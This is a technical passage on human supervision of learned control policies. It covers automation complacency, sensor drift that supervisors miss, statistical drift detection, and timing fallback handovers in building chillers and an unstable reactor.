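Reliable automation causes a different problem because people check it less. In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), participants did simulated flight tasks while an automatic system monitored the engine gauges. They noticed 82 per cent of the system's failures when its reliability varied, but only 33 per cent when it was constant. People whose only task was to watch the gauges did much better, so divided attention was part of the problem.

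None of these studies involved policies trained on surrogates, but there is little reason to expect people to supervise such policies better. Improving the policy can make supervision worse, because failures become rarer, a larger share of the alarms are false, and the supervisor has more reason to do something else. A team can test supervision by occasionally inserting harmless faults and recording how many the supervisor catches and how quickly.

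### Errors that supervisors notice and errors they miss

People are good at noticing sudden, visible failures, such as a robot that falls, drops an object or opens the wrong drawer. They may not need to know anything about the surrogate to do so. They are much worse at noticing errors that develop slowly, leave no visible trace or look like normal operation.

Slow drift is the clearest example of an error that a supervisor can miss. In the buildings that Luo and colleagues studied, temperature sensors gradually lost their calibration, and dirt reduced the chillers' performance over months or years. If a sensor drifts by 0.02 °C a day, no daily report looks unusual, but after 100 days the reading is 2 °C off. A controller that relies on this sensor will hold the wrong temperature while the supervisor's screen shows the right one, and only a second, independent thermometer would reveal the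 error.

Behaviour that looks strange can also be correct. One chiller's sensor read 2 °F higher than the sensor on the main pipe, where the limit was 45 °F. The learned controller set this chiller to 47 °F, which produced water at 45 °F in the main pipe. A supervisor who saw only the setting might have overridden it unnecessarily.

Supervisors also overlook equipment wear and missed chances to do better. A person in a warm room can't tell that the compressor is wearing out or that another schedule would have used less electricity.

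A program can detect drift better than a person can, by averaging the surrogate's signed prediction errors over time. Suppose single predictions have random errors with a standard deviation of 0.5 °C, and the system starts running 0.05 °C warmer than predicted, a shift too small to see in a single reading. A week of readings at five-minute intervals gives 2,016 errors. If they are independent, their average has a standard error of about 0.011 °C, which is small enough to reveal the shift. Successive errors are usually correlated, so in practice the check would take longer. It would also miss any drift that affects the prediction and the measurement equally.

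### Giving the supervisor time

The simplest way to help a supervisor is to slow the policy down, for example by limiting how much it can change a setting at each step. This works if the machine waits for commands, as a robot arm at a table usually does. It can do harm if the system keeps changing between commands. In the unstable reactor, the weak control lets the distance from the target grow by 3 per cent a step. If a step takes a twentieth of a second, the distance grows about fifteenfold in the 4.6 seconds that a typical driver needed to take over, and slowing the policy's corrections would make it grow faster. If a step takes five minutes, the supervisor can act before the next one.

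When most actions are reversible, operators also have time to review the others. An operator can't usefully approve 288 settings a day, but if only two would be hard to undo, they can examine those two and let the policy choose the rest. The team also has to consider sequences of actions, because many small steps can add up to something irreversible. For example, drawing a little heat from a storage tank is harmless, but doing it repeatedly all afternoon may leave the building without heat for the night.

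The supervisor also needs a safe fallback controller, and must hand over to it while it can still recover. Suppose a controller can change the reactor's temperature by at most 1 unit per step. Without control, a distance of x grows by 0.05x per step, so once x exceeds 20, no controller can bring it back. If the handover takes ten steps and x grows by 3 per cent in each, the alarm has to sound before x reaches about 14.9.

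The team can't calculate this threshold from the surrogate, which predicts that the temperature returns to its target without any control and so would put no limit on x. Instead, the team has to find the threshold by testing the fallback controller on the real system, starting well inside the expected limit.
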